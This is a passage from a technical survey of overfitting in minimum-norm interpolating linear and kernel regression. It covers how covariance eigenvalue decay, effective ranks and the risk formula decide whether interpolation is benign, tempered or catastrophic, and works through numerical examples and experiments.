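For the spectrum with five eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001, n = 100 gives κ ≈ 0.104, close to S/n = 0.1. The large directions add 0.041 to v and the small ones add 0.009, so v ≈ 0.050 and the noise error is about 0.053σ². The expression k*/n + n/R_{k*} was 0.06 for this spectrum, but it gives the risk only up to an unknown constant.

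### Equal variances

Suppose that all p eigenvalues equal 1. The equation for κ becomes p/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = p/n − 1 and every s_i equals n/p. Then v = (1/n)·p·(n/p)² = n/p, and the noise error is

σ²(n/p)/(1 − n/p) = σ²n/(p − n).

The unlearned signal is ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p)², so the signal error is ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p), exactly as Belkin and colleagues found for Gaussian inputs. Their noise error has p − n − 1 in the denominator instead of p − n, which matters only when p is close to n.

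| p/n | κ | v | Noise error, formula | Noise error, exact for n = 100 | Signal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 10σ² | 11.1σ² | 0.09‖θ*‖² |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | σ² | 1.01σ² | 0.5‖θ*‖² |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.111σ² | 0.111σ² | 0.9‖θ*‖² |
| 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0101σ² | 0.0101σ² | 0.99‖θ*‖² |

The sample size affects the risk only through the ratio p/n. To bring the noise error below one per cent of σ², p must exceed 101n, and by then the fit has lost 99 per cent of the signal.

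The formula is unreliable when p is very close to n. At p = n + 2 it gives a noise error of nσ²/2, half the exact value of nσ². At p = n + 1 it gives nσ², but the exact expectation is infinite. Proofs of the formula therefore assume that p/n stays away from 1.

### Where the formula is a theorem and where it is an assumption

Several groups derived the formula before anyone had proved it in general. Mallinar and colleagues, who base their classification on it, list derivations using a replica calculation from statistical physics, a differential equation and other approximate methods, and call them nonrigorous.

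Hastie and colleagues proved a version for p proportional to n, with a bound on the absolute error. Such a bound is not very informative when the risk is close to zero, but it is enough to establish failure, because the risk stays above a positive constant when interpolation fails.

Cheng and Montanari bound the relative error instead and allow p to be much larger than n, or infinite. They write x = Σ^{1/2}z and assume either that the components of z are independent and sub-Gaussian or that every convex function of z that changes by at most one per unit of distance stays close to its mean. The second assumption permits some dependence between components but still excludes the features cos θ, cos 2θ, cos 3θ, …, which all depend on a single random angle θ.

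Their results are strongest for ridge regression with a moderate penalty. When p is proportional to n, the relative error is about 1/n for the noise error and 1/√n for the signal error, up to slowly growing factors. For the interpolator, they first compare it with ridge regression at a tiny penalty. This step needs a lower bound on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, and the earlier lower bounds gave no information about such small eigenvalues. The resulting rate is much slower. When p/n lies between two constants above 1 and the covariance eigenvalues are of comparable size, the relative error is of order n^(−1/14) for the noise and n^(−1/28) for the signal. For infinitely many covariance eigenvalues that decay roughly like a power of their index i, it is of order n^(−1/15) for the noise.

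These guarantees are weak at realistic sample sizes, since n^(−1/14) is still 0.37 at a million examples. Cheng and Montanari do not expect the exponents for proportional p to be tight, and simulations support this view. Imanov and colleagues simulated 100 interpolators for each of four spectra, with n = 150 and p ≈ 3,000, and found that the average risk was within 3 per cent of the formula's prediction for every spectrum.

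Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed, often infinite, list of non-linear features of the input, and these features are rarely independent. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove the formula for a class of kernels that includes those depending only on the inner product of two inputs, when the inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere. Their proof requires moderately light tails only in the leading features. For the remaining features, it requires their contribution to XXᵀ to be close to a multiple of the identity. They also tested the formula on up to 20,000 images of handwritten digits, using three standard kernels and no penalty, and the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones.

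For features that fully satisfy the concentration property, the formula's relative error is about 1/√n, uniformly over all signals. But at zero penalty, this guarantee needs a spectrum whose tail has effective rank r_k much larger than n, and the spectrum often has no such tail when interpolation fails. With p = 10n equal eigenvalues, r_k never exceeds 10n, so the error bound does not shrink as n grows, and we have to use the slower rate of Cheng and Montanari. With λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ, r_k is always 2 and neither theorem applies, so the two theorems do not establish the formula for that spectrum, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

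With dependent features the formula can also be wrong. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) shows that eigenvalues with power-law decay, for which the formula predicts a finite limit, can lead to catastrophic overfitting when the features are sub-Gaussian but dependent. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives a numerical example on the unit disk. The noise error stays bounded as n grows with a Laplacian kernel, as it would for independent features, but diverges with the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer (a kernel that describes the training of very wide networks). The formula is too optimistic in both cases, so the spectrum alone does not determine whether overfitting is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues list the Gaussian assumption among the limitations of their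 theory and say that it should be checked for each kernel.

### Interpolation compared with tuned ridge

A large excess risk need not be the fault of interpolation. The signal may be too hard to learn from n examples by any amount of shrinkage. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, separate the two by comparing the interpolator with tuned ridge, meaning ridge regression at the penalty that gives the least risk. They take the formula as exact and work with the total test error, which is the excess risk plus σ²:

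(σ²v + b)/(1 − v) + σ² = (σ² + b)/(1 − v).

The factor 1/(1 − v) is their overfitting coefficient. They prove that, for any signal, the interpolator's test error is at most 1/(1 − v) times that of tuned ridge.

The proof takes a few lines. With a penalty τ, the equation for κ becomes ∑_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + τ/κ = n, and the rest of the formula keeps its form. Write b_τ and v_τ for the resulting values. A larger τ means a larger κ, hence more shrinkage and a larger unlearned signal, so b_τ ≥ b. Since 1/(1 − v_τ) is at least 1, ridge regression at any penalty has test error

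(σ² + b_τ)/(1 − v_τ) ≥ σ² + b_τ ≥ σ² + b.

The right-hand side is (1 − v) times the interpolator's test error, which proves the claim.

No factor smaller than 1/(1 − v) bounds the ratio of the interpolator's test error to that of tuned ridge for every signal. If θ* = 0, the best ridge penalty is infinite, so tuned ridge predicts zero and has test error σ², while the interpolator has test error σ²/(1 − v). With equal variances, the worst-case ratio is therefore p/(p − n), which is 11 at p/n = 1.1, 2 at p/n = 2, 1.11 at p/n = 10 and 1.01 at p/n = 100.

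For other signals the ratio can be much closer to 1. With p = 2n equal variances again and a strong signal, ‖θ*‖² = 10σ², the interpolator has test error 7σ². The best penalty, τ = 0.2n, lowers this only to about 6.74σ². The interpolator's error is therefore only about 4 per cent higher, although the coefficient is 2, and both estimators do badly. Zhou and colleagues also give a lower bound on the ratio, σ²/(1 − v) divided by the test error of tuned ridge. If tuned ridge approaches the best possible error σ² as n grows, the ratio therefore approaches the coefficient 1/(1 − v).

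They therefore use "benign" differently from usual. They call overfitting benign when the interpolator does as well as tuned ridge regression, which can happen even when both have large excess risk.

By the same argument, any penalty below the best one, including zero, gives a test error of at most 1/(1 − v) times the optimum. When v is close to zero, the test error therefore changes little between no penalty and the best one.

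### Lower bounds on the noise fraction

The equation for κ has no closed solution in general, so it is not obvious from a given spectrum whether v is small. Zhou and colleagues bound v from below with the effective ranks r_k and R_k. Fix a constant a > 0 and let k be the first index below n at which k + a·r_k ≥ n, or k = n if there is none. Then

v ≥ max{ (a/(a + 1))²·k/n, (1/(a + 1)²)·(1 − k/n)²·n/R_k }.

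Both terms use the same upper bound on κ. Each of the first k fractions s_i is below 1, and each later one is below λ_i/κ, so n < k + S_k/κ, where S_k is the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th. This gives κ < S_k/(n − k). Because the index k − 1 did not meet the condition, this bound implies λ_k > aκ. Each of the first k directions therefore has s_i > a/(a + 1), and summing their squares gives the first term.

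The index k does meet the condition, so every later eigenvalue is at most a·S_k/(n − k). Hence λ_i + κ is at most (a + 1)S_k/(n − k) in the tail, and the squared tail fractions sum to at least (n − k)²/((a + 1)²R_k). Dividing by n gives the second term.

There is a matching upper bound. For any k < n with R_k > n,

1/(1 − v) ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻²·(1 − n/R_k)⁻¹.

For equal eigenvalues and k = 0 this is an equality. Taking a = 1 and putting the two bounds together yields a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let k_n be the first k < n with k + r_k ≥ n. Then the overfitting coefficient tends to 1 if and only if

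k_n/n → 0 and n/R_{k_n} → 0.

The spectrum may change with n, and the signal has no effect. If p = 1.5n and the eigenvalues are equal, k_n is 0 but n/R_0 is 2/3 for every n, so the coefficient stays bounded away from 1.

These are the same two ratios as in the expression k*/n + n/R_{k*} of Bartlett and colleagues. Imanov and colleagues make the agreement explicit. If k counts the eigenvalues that are at least κ, and k ≤ n/2, then

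¼(k/n + n/(4R_k)) ≤ v ≤ k/n + 4n/R_k.

For the spectrum with five large eigenvalues, this places v between 0.013 and 0.09; its true value is 0.050. So v has the same order as the earlier expression, with small, known constants that do not depend on the distribution of the inputs. That distribution does affect whether the formula describes the actual risk. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applies directly to that risk, and is safer to use where nobody has proved the formula, as for λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ with independent sub-Gaussian components.

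The formula does give more information once v is large. With a = 1 the lower bound above never exceeds ¼, so in that form it cannot show that the noise error diverges. For some spectra, λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ among them, a value of a that grows with n does show it. Zhou and colleagues take a more direct route with a second bound, which holds for any k ≥ n:

v ≥ (n/k)·((k − n)/(k − n + r_k))².

The inequality for v follows from splitting the sum ∑_i s_i = n at k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first k terms add up to at most √k · √(∑_i s_i²) = √(k·n·v). The remaining terms add up to at most S_k/κ, which is bounded using κ ≥ λ_{k+1}((k + r_k)/n − 1).

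The bound is useful when r_k is small compared with k − n, because then a k only slightly above n makes both factors close to 1. With λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ we have r_k = 2. At n = 100 and k = 121 the bound is v ≥ 0.69, so the formula's noise error is at least 2.2σ². At n = 10,000 and k = 10,200 the bound is v ≥ 0.96, which gives a noise error of at least nearly 25σ². In this example, more data make the interpolator worse. The actual noise error can be much larger than the bound, since solving for κ at n = 100 gives about 68σ². For other fixed spectra, the behaviour depends on how r_k grows with k.

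### How small a change in Σ can cause failure

Since v depends on the spectrum through κ, one can ask which eigenvalues it is sensitive to. Imanov and colleagues differentiate v with respect to the logarithm of a single eigenvalue and obtain

∂v/∂(log λ_j) = (2/n)·s_j(1 − s_j)·(s_j − s̄),

where s̄ is the average of the s_i with weights s_i(1 − s_i). The factor s_j(1 − s_j) is at most the smaller of λ_j/κ and κ/λ_j. An eigenvalue a thousand times larger or smaller than κ therefore has almost no individual influence. If λ_j is far above κ, the fit already learns that direction almost completely, and a larger eigenvalue cannot make it learn more than all of it. If λ_j is far below κ, the fit ignores the direction before and after the change. (Very many tiny eigenvalues can still matter together, because their sum helps to fix κ.)

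Raising an eigenvalue increases v if the fit learns that direction more than the average s̄, and decreases v otherwise. Slightly raising a tail eigenvalue can therefore make the noise easier to absorb.

A tiny change in Σ can therefore make a harmless interpolator fail if it moves enough eigenvalues close to κ. Imanov and colleagues start from one eigenvalue equal to 1 and n² eigenvalues equal to 1/n². The tail sums to 1, so κ is about 1/n, which is n times larger than each tail eigenvalue. Here v is at most 4/n, and the noise error tends to zero. They then raise n of the small eigenvalues from 1/n² to 1/n.

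The change affects only about one in every n eigenvalues. It is below 1/n in operator norm (the largest eigenvalue, for a covariance matrix) and below 1/√n in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Both norms of Σ are at least 1, so the relative change vanishes as n grows.

But the n raised eigenvalues now lie close to κ. Write κ = K/n. Each raised direction has s_i = 1/(1 + K), and the remaining small ones together contribute about n/K to the sum of the fractions. Dividing the equation for κ by n gives, in the limit,

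1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1,

whose positive solution is the golden ratio, K ≈ 1.618. The fit learns about 38 per cent of each raised direction, so v tends to 0.38² ≈ 0.146 and the noise error to about 0.171σ². Simulations at n = 240 and p = 57,600 gave v = 0.151, against 0.148 from the formula at that size. The effective ranks register the change as well: R_1 drops from n² to about 4n, so n/R_1 goes from 1/n to about ¼.

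Very large changes to Σ, on the other hand, can be harmless if they have low rank. If Σ changes by a matrix of rank k, for example by the addition of k new directions with enormous variance, v changes by at most 3k/n, however large the change is. Such a change alters the number of eigenvalues above any given level by at most k, so ∑_i s_i² changes by at most k when κ is held fixed. Adjusting κ so that the fractions add up to n again changes ∑_i s_i² by at most 2k more.

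In simulations with n = 200 and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, Imanov and colleagues replaced up to 80 eigenvalues by values as large as a million, and v rose by roughly k/n. They also construct a case in which the change tends to exactly k/n, so the constant 3 is at most three times too large. To turn vanishing noise error into a constant, a change must therefore affect a number of directions proportional to n. (The bound says nothing about the signal error, which depends on where the signal lies.)

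They tried similar changes on real data, using 3,000 random non-linear features of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, with n = 300. Increasing the variance tenfold in 300 directions with eigenvalues well below κ lowered the formula's v from 0.527 to 0.465 (0.470 in simulation). A thousandfold increase raised it to 0.730 (0.727 in simulation), though this changed Σ by only 28 per cent in operator norm.

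The formula was less accurate when Imanov and colleagues amplified the 20 largest directions a thousandfold. Those eigenvalues were already far above κ, so the formula predicts no change in v. In simulations, v rose from 0.56 to 0.78, which raises the noise error from about 1.3σ² to 3.4σ². They attribute the increase to dependence between the high-variance and low-variance features of real images, which no function of the eigenvalues alone can capture.

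## Which eigenvalue decays fail when the covariance is fixed

In many applications the data distribution stays the same as the sample grows. We therefore fix Σ, with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, and let n tend to infinity. Interpolation is then possible at every n, and if the components of the inputs are independent, whether the minimum-norm interpolator generalises depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

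### Slow decay with a finite sum

Bartlett and colleagues call a covariance benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. The ratio r_0/n controls their bound on the signal error. For the family

λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1)

they prove that Σ is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1. The spectrum 1/(k ln²(k+1)) therefore qualifies, but k^(−1.01) does not.

Two requirements leave only this narrow range. The eigenvalues must have a finite sum, because the sum is the expected squared length of an input. This rules out α < 1, and also α = 1 with β ≤ 1. They must also decay slowly, because k*/n tends to zero only if r_k grows faster than k. (Bartlett and colleagues prove this equivalence for spectra whose r_k increases with k.)

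The finite sum limits how fast r_k can grow. Let S_k be the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th. Dropping one more eigenvalue gives

S_{k+1} = S_k − λ_{k+1} = S_k(1 − 1/r_k),

so S_k is S_0 times the product of the factors 1 − 1/r_i for i < k. If the sum is finite, S_k tends to zero, and the product can do that only if ∑1/r_i is infinite. Growth like k^1.1 or k ln²k is therefore impossible, since the reciprocals of those sequences have a finite sum. Growth like k ln k is possible, and α = 1 with β > 1 produces it.

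The exponent can approach 1 as n grows, in which case the spectrum is no longer fixed. For λ_k = k^(−(1+a_n)), Bartlett and colleagues show that the covariances are benign if and only if a_n tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. If a_n stays away from zero, the decay is too fast, and if it shrinks as fast as 1/n, the eigenvalue sum, about 1/a_n, is no longer small compared with n. (In a finite dimension that grows with n, the sum is always finite and many more spectra are benign.)

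### Power laws

Let λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1. Replacing the sum by an integral gives S_k ≈ k^(1−α)/(α − 1), and dividing by λ_{k+1} gives

r_k ≈ k/(α − 1).

For a power law with exponent α > 1, the split index is k* ≈ b(α − 1)n, where b is again the constant in the split-index condition r_k ≥ bn. For α = 2 this is about bn, which is more than the sample size, and for α = 1.5 it is about bn/2. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues is then either σ²/c or at least (σ²/c)·b(α − 1). Neither depends on n, so the interpolator fails for every such power law, whatever the signal.

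The risk formula gives the size of the failure. Recall that κ solves ∑s_i = n with s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), and that ∑s_i² = nv. Treat n as a continuous variable. When ln κ increases slightly, each s_i falls at the rate s_i(1 − s_i), so

dn/d(ln κ) = −∑ s_i(1 − s_i) = −n(1 − v).

Rearranging gives

1/(1 − v) = −d(ln κ)/d(ln n).

The noise error is σ²v/(1 − v), which equals σ²(1/(1 − v) − 1). It therefore depends only on how fast κ falls as the sample grows. If κ falls like 1/n, the noise error tends to zero. If κ falls like a faster power of n, the noise error tends to a positive constant.

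For a power law, replacing ∑s_i by an integral and rescaling the index shows that the sum is proportional to κ^(−1/α). Hence κ is proportional to n^(−α), 1/(1 − v) tends to α, and

v → 1 − 1/α,  noise error → (α − 1)σ².

For α = 1.5 this gives v → 1/3 and a noise error of 0.5σ². For α = 2 it gives v → 1/2 and a noise error of σ², so the interpolator has twice the squared error of the best linear rule. Mallinar and colleagues first obtained this limit by evaluating two integrals, and remarked that the cancellation leading to such a simple answer suggested a shorter derivation.

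The limit is also the excess risk because the signal error vanishes. With Σ fixed, κ tends to zero, so every s_i tends to one and the fit eventually learns every direction of non-zero variance. Mallinar and colleagues assume only that the signal has finite variance and puts no weight on directions of zero variance.

For α = 2 the sum has a closed form, and the noise error at sample size n is (2n − 1)/(2n + 1) times σ², up to a negligible correction. This gives 0.905σ² at n = 10 and 0.990σ² at n = 100, so the noise error rises slightly with more data before levelling off. Cheng and Montanari saw the same rise and plateau when they simulated interpolators with Gaussian inputs. Their approximation theorem for interpolation covers the noise error under power laws, so the limit (α − 1)σ² is rigorous for inputs that meet its assumptions.

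They also computed that a ridge penalty shrinking like n^(1−α) lowers the noise error, but the error still tends to a positive constant. For α = 2, a penalty of about 4.9/n reduces that constant from σ² to σ²/3. According to the risk formula, a penalty that stays fixed as n grows makes the noise error tend to zero, because κ can then fall no faster than 1/n.

The same relation shows that the noise error falls slowly even in the benign case. For α = 1 and β > 1, κ is about S_n/n, which is proportional to 1/(n ln^(β−1) n), and the noise error is about (β − 1)σ²/ln n. Halving this error therefore requires squaring the sample size. For β = 2, it is roughly 0.14σ² at a thousand examples and 0.07σ² at a million.

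### Exponential decay

Under exponential decay, as in the example λ_i = 2^(−i), r_k stays bounded, so the floor σ²/c applies once n is large. The formula predicts an excess risk much worse than a constant.

Let λ_i = ρ^i with ρ < 1. Except when ρ is close to one and n is small, the solution for κ is almost exactly the geometric mean of λ_n and λ_{n+1}. The fractions s_i then pair up around that point, one from each side, and each pair adds up to one. So κ shrinks by the factor ρ with every new example, and the relation above gives a noise error of about

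σ²(n ln(1/ρ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 this agrees with the earlier value of 68σ² at n = 100 and gives about 6,900σ² at n = 10,000.

When the eigenvalues decay slowly, the noise error becomes large only at large sample sizes. For ρ = 0.999 the formula gives a noise error of about 0.05σ² at n = 100, 0.58σ² at n = 1,000 and 9σ² at n = 10,000, so an experiment with 100 examples would make overfitting look harmless.

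The existing theorems do not establish the formula for such spectra. Cheng and Montanari's result for power laws requires the ratio λ_{i/2}/λ_i to stay bounded, but this ratio is 2^(i/2) when λ_i = 2^(−i). The error term in their more general theorem for interpolators also contains a ratio that grows exponentially for these eigenvalues.

The exact constant may also be unreliable. The sum ∑s_i(1 − s_i) roughly counts the directions that the fit learns only partly, and for ρ = 1/2 it is about 1.4 at every n. That is too few directions to average out the randomness of the sample, so the actual noise error probably varies by a constant factor from one training set to the next.

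The linear growth has better support. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* states a theorem that, for independent sub-Gaussian features and exponentially decaying eigenvalues, the excess risk is at least a constant times n with high probability. The theorem assumes a finite number of features, at least a large enough multiple of n. For exponential decay, however, the supporting estimate of how small the eigenvalues of XXᵀ become covers only Gaussian features whose number is a fixed multiple of n. In simulations with Gaussian features and p = 10n, the test error rose steadily with n under exponential decay and stayed bounded under power-law decay.

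tr(C) is of order n for the same reason that the error is large at p = n + 1 with equal variances. The smallest eigenvalue of A_{−i} (XXᵀ without direction i) is far smaller than most of the others, so nearly all of the first n directions each contribute an amount of order one to tr(C), instead of about 1/n.

### The ratio k/r_k

Mallinar and colleagues proved, taking the formula as exact, that power laws are tempered and that spectra decaying at least as fast as i^(−ln i) are catastrophic. They conjectured that every decay slower than all power laws with α > 1 is benign and every faster one catastrophic. Zhou and colleagues replaced the comparison with power laws by a single ratio. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, again taking the formula as exact, they prove that overfitting is

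- benign if k/r_k → 0,
- tempered if k/r_k tends to a positive finite number,
- catastrophic if k/r_k → ∞.

The ratio equals kλ_{k+1}/S_k, which is approximately −d(ln S_k)/d(ln k), the rate at which the tail sum S_k falls on a log-log scale. Unless the decay is very fast, κ is roughly a constant times S_n/n, so 1/(1 − v) is roughly 1 + n/r_n. For a power law, 1/(1 − v) converges to exactly α.

| Spectrum λ_i | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Noise error for large n (formula) |
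|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln²(i+1)) | k ln k | 0 | σ²/ln n |
| i^(−1.5) | 2k | 0.5 | 0.5σ² |
| i^(−2) | k | 1 | σ² |
| i^(−ln i) | k/(2 ln k) | ∞ | 2σ² ln n |
| 2^(−i) | 2 | ∞ | 0.69σ²n |

The catastrophic spectra in the table behave very differently at realistic sample sizes, because 2 ln n is only about 28 when n is one million.

The catastrophic case follows from the earlier lower bound on v for k ≥ n, with k slightly above n. For the other cases Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε > 0 and large enough n, 1/(1 − v) is at most

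(1 + ε)² · max_k [λ_{k+1}/λ_{k+2} + (k + 1)/(ε(r_k − 1))],

with the maximum over a range of k proportional to n. If k/r_k tends to zero and neighbouring eigenvalues become nearly equal, the bound tends to (1 + ε)², again with ε arbitrary. For α = 2 the best choice, ε = 1/2, gives 6.75, although the true limit is 2. The bound therefore identifies the regime but is a poor estimate of the error.

The rule does not cover spectra for which k/r_k has no limit. Cheng and Montanari give an example whose eigenvalues fall in steps, with λ_i = 3^(−s) for 2^s ≤ i < 2^(s+1). Within each step k/r_k rises from about 1/3 to about 1, and it drops back when the next step begins. The noise error given by the formula still settles at (log₂3 − 1)σ² ≈ 0.585σ², apart from a tiny oscillation. This is the value for a power law with exponent log₂3.

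### Kernel experiments

Mallinar and colleagues tested the power-law prediction on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They drew 10,000 independent Gaussian features with variances i^(−α), added noise of variance 1 to the labels, and fitted the interpolator at increasing n. The test error, including the noise in the test labels, approached α and was close to it at n = 1,024 across the exponents they tried.

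The next experiments used actual kernels, whose features are not independent. The inputs were uniform on a sphere and the labels were pure noise of variance 1, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error fell towards zero. Without a penalty, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off at a positive value and the Gaussian kernel's error eventually diverged.

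These outcomes match the kernels' spectra. On a d-dimensional input space the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel decay like i^(−(d+1)/d), so α − 1 = 1/d and the predicted excess risk is σ²/d. In the experiments it did fall roughly in proportion to 1/d, though Mallinar and colleagues could not tell whether the constant of proportionality was exactly one. (For kernels of this type there are also proofs of inconsistency that do not treat the features as independent.)

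The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay like e^(−i^(2/d)), which is faster than any power. But for d ≥ 2 the ratio k/r_k is at most about (2/d)k^(2/d), which does not reach 1 until k = (d/2)^(d/2). That is about 3,000 for d = 10 and ten billion for d = 20. High dimension can therefore delay catastrophic overfitting beyond any available sample size. Mallinar and colleagues saw this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, where the unpenalised Gaussian kernel did worse than the Laplace kernel but did not look catastrophic. On a sphere in about a thousand dimensions, its error had still not diverged at a million examples.

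### Neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues had no formula for neural networks, so they used what they call noise profiles, which plot test error against the share of training labels flipped at random. As n grows, a benign method's profile falls to the best possible error, even with many flipped labels, while a tempered method's profile converges to a curve above that error.

They trained wide residual networks, a standard image-recognition design, on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs (animals against vehicles) until the networks fitted every label. As n grew, the profiles settled on a curve that rose with the label noise. The same happened with the ten-class version and with a much simpler task, in which a small network had only to learn to give every input the same label. Even with up to 360,000 examples, slight label noise caused errors.

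Stopping training early changed the result. On photographs of house-number digits 0 and 1, networks stopped at the best point approached zero test error despite the flipped labels, while networks trained to interpolation converged to a roughly linear profile. In a regression task with noisy labels around a constant, the test error fell almost to the optimum, then rose once the training error dropped below the noise variance.

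These experiments show that interpolating networks are not benign at the sizes tested, but any claim about the large-sample limit is an extrapolation. The Gaussian kernel on MNIST also looked tempered, although theory predicts that it will eventually diverge, so a flat curve at 60,000 examples cannot rule out catastrophic overfitting at larger sample sizes. Most of the network experiments concern classification, where the error cannot exceed that of random guessing. Their profiles had a slope of about one, whereas the regression formula predicts α − 1, which is usually smaller for the kernels that describe wide networks.

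### Power laws with dependent features

Later work supports the classification for independent features but not for kernels in general. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* proves upper and lower bounds showing that power-law decay leads to tempered overfitting when the features are independent and sub-Gaussian. The upper bound holds because the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least a constant times nλ_n, which limits how much its inverse can amplify the noise.

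For dependent features, the constant becomes a random factor that may shrink to zero as n grows, in which case the upper bound on the risk no longer holds. In separate simulations with the features cos kx and sin kx, the smallest eigenvalue fell far below nλ_n. The only evidence so far that this can make overfitting catastrophic under a power law is numerical, from the divergence of the neural tangent kernel on the unit disk described earlier. Mallinar and colleagues had classed such kernels as tempered for inputs on the surface of a sphere rather than a disk, but the spectrum follows a power law in both cases.

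However, a tiny smallest eigenvalue is not enough to cause divergence. With the Laplace kernel and Gaussian inputs on the real line, the smallest eigenvalue also fell far below nλ_n, but the test error stayed bounded. It is an open question which property of the features, beyond their variances, separates this kernel from the neural tangent kernel.

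## Too few or too many samples in a finite dimension

Most data have a finite number of features p, and once n exceeds p the minimum-norm solution becomes ordinary least squares. For a finite spectrum we therefore need to know which sample sizes below p give a small noise error. There is usually a range of such sample sizes, and the interpolator fails when n is below or above it.

### The window

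If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise error is within constant factors of σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). Suppose the spectrum has a wide gap after its first few eigenvalues, so that k* stays the same over a long range of n. Then R_{k*} is also constant, so k*/n falls and n/R_{k*} rises as n grows. Their sum is smallest at n = √(k*·R_{k*}), where it equals 2√(k*/R_{k*}).

Take 50 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 100,000 equal to 0.00001. The small ones sum to 1, so r_49 = 2 and r_50 = R_50 = 100,000. The split index is 50 whenever bn lies between 51 and 100,000, where b is the constant in the condition r_k ≥ bn. The equation for κ in the risk formula becomes

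50/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.00001 + κ) = n.

At n = 1,000 this gives κ ≈ 0.00104, so the interpolator learns 99.9 per cent of each large direction and 0.95 per cent of each small one. The squares of these fractions sum to 49.9 over the large directions and 9.0 over the small ones, or 58.9 in total. Dividing by n gives v ≈ 0.059, and the noise error is 0.063σ². The same calculation applies to other sample sizes.

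| n | 50/n | n/100,000 | Noise error (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.93σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.063σ² |
| 2,240 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.046σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.12σ² |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.0σ² |
| 90,000 | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 9.0σ² |

At n = 100 the interpolator has two examples for each large direction. An ordinary regression with 50 variables and 100 examples would do about as badly, with a noise error of 1.02σ² for Gaussian inputs. At n = 90,000 there are almost as many examples as directions, so the tail has too few directions for the interpolator to fit the noise without a large increase in prediction error.

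The best sample size is about √(50 × 100,000) ≈ 2,240. The noise error is fairly flat around its minimum, staying below 0.1σ² from about 580 to 8,600 examples. The minimum error is proportional to √(k*/R_{k*}), so halving it takes four times as many small directions.

An analyst with 50,000 examples from this distribution would therefore do better to discard 47,000 of them and interpolate the rest, at least if the signal lies in the 50 large directions. Collecting more data also helps eventually, but only when n is far larger than p. For Gaussian inputs and n > p + 1, least squares has noise error σ²p/(n − p − 1), which falls back to 0.046σ² at about 2.3 million examples, roughly a thousand times the best sample size for interpolation.

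Without a gap, the trade-off changes because k* grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues work out the case λ_i = i^(−α) for i ≤ p, with 0 < α < 1 and no further eigenvalues. Here k*/n is of order (n/p)^(1/α − 1), so both noise terms rise with n. If n is too small, the interpolator fails to recover the signal, because the sum of the eigenvalues, which is of order p^(1−α), must be small compared with n. The covariance is benign exactly when p grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2 and a million features, n has to be well above 1,000 and well below a million.

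### Fast decay plus a small constant

Exponentially decaying eigenvalues are the worst case for a fixed covariance. In a finite dimension, a tiny amount of extra variance in every direction is enough to repair them. Bartlett and colleagues consider

λ_i = γ_i + ε_n for i ≤ p_n, and λ_i = 0 for i > p_n,

where γ_i is within constant factors of e^(−i/τ) for a fixed τ. Such a spectrum arises when somebody adds independent noise of variance ε_n to every coordinate of the inputs. (This ε_n has nothing to do with the label noise.) They prove that these covariances are benign if and only if three conditions hold as n grows:

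- p_n/n → ∞,
- ε_n p_n/n → 0,
- ln(n/(ε_n p_n))/n → 0, so that ε_n p_n is not exponentially small in n.

The dimension must grow faster than the sample size because the effective rank R_k is at most p_n − k, the number of remaining directions. The term n/R_{k*} is therefore at least n/p_n.

The low-variance directions shrink the fit like a ridge penalty of strength ε_n p_n, so the fit keeps most of the signal when ε_n p_n is small compared with n.

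ε_n p_n has a lower limit because k*/n must go to zero. The constant part can absorb noise only after the decaying part has dropped below about ε_n p_n/n, which takes k* ≈ τ ln(n/(ε_n p_n)) directions. If ε_n p_n were e^(−cn) for some constant c > 0, k* would be about τcn, a fixed fraction of n, and the noise error would stay above a positive constant.

The logarithm makes this last condition very weak. For example, with γ_i = 2^(−i), n = 1,000 and p = 100,000, the risk formula gives a noise error of about 690σ² without the constant part. Adding 0.0000001 to every eigenvalue raises the total variance by one per cent. Then k* is about 17 and the formula gives 0.025σ².

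When all three conditions hold, Bartlett and colleagues also bound the excess risk by a constant times

(1 + ε_n p_n)/n + ln(n/(ε_n p_n))/n + max{1/n, n/p_n}.

For a fixed dimension and a fixed ε, this expression gives the same window as before, since every term except n/p_n falls as n grows. They regard slowly decaying or constant eigenvalues in a large finite dimension as the generic setting for benign overfitting, but this requires p to keep growing. If the features stay the same while the data accumulate, n eventually catches up with p.

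### A lower bound that depends only on n and p

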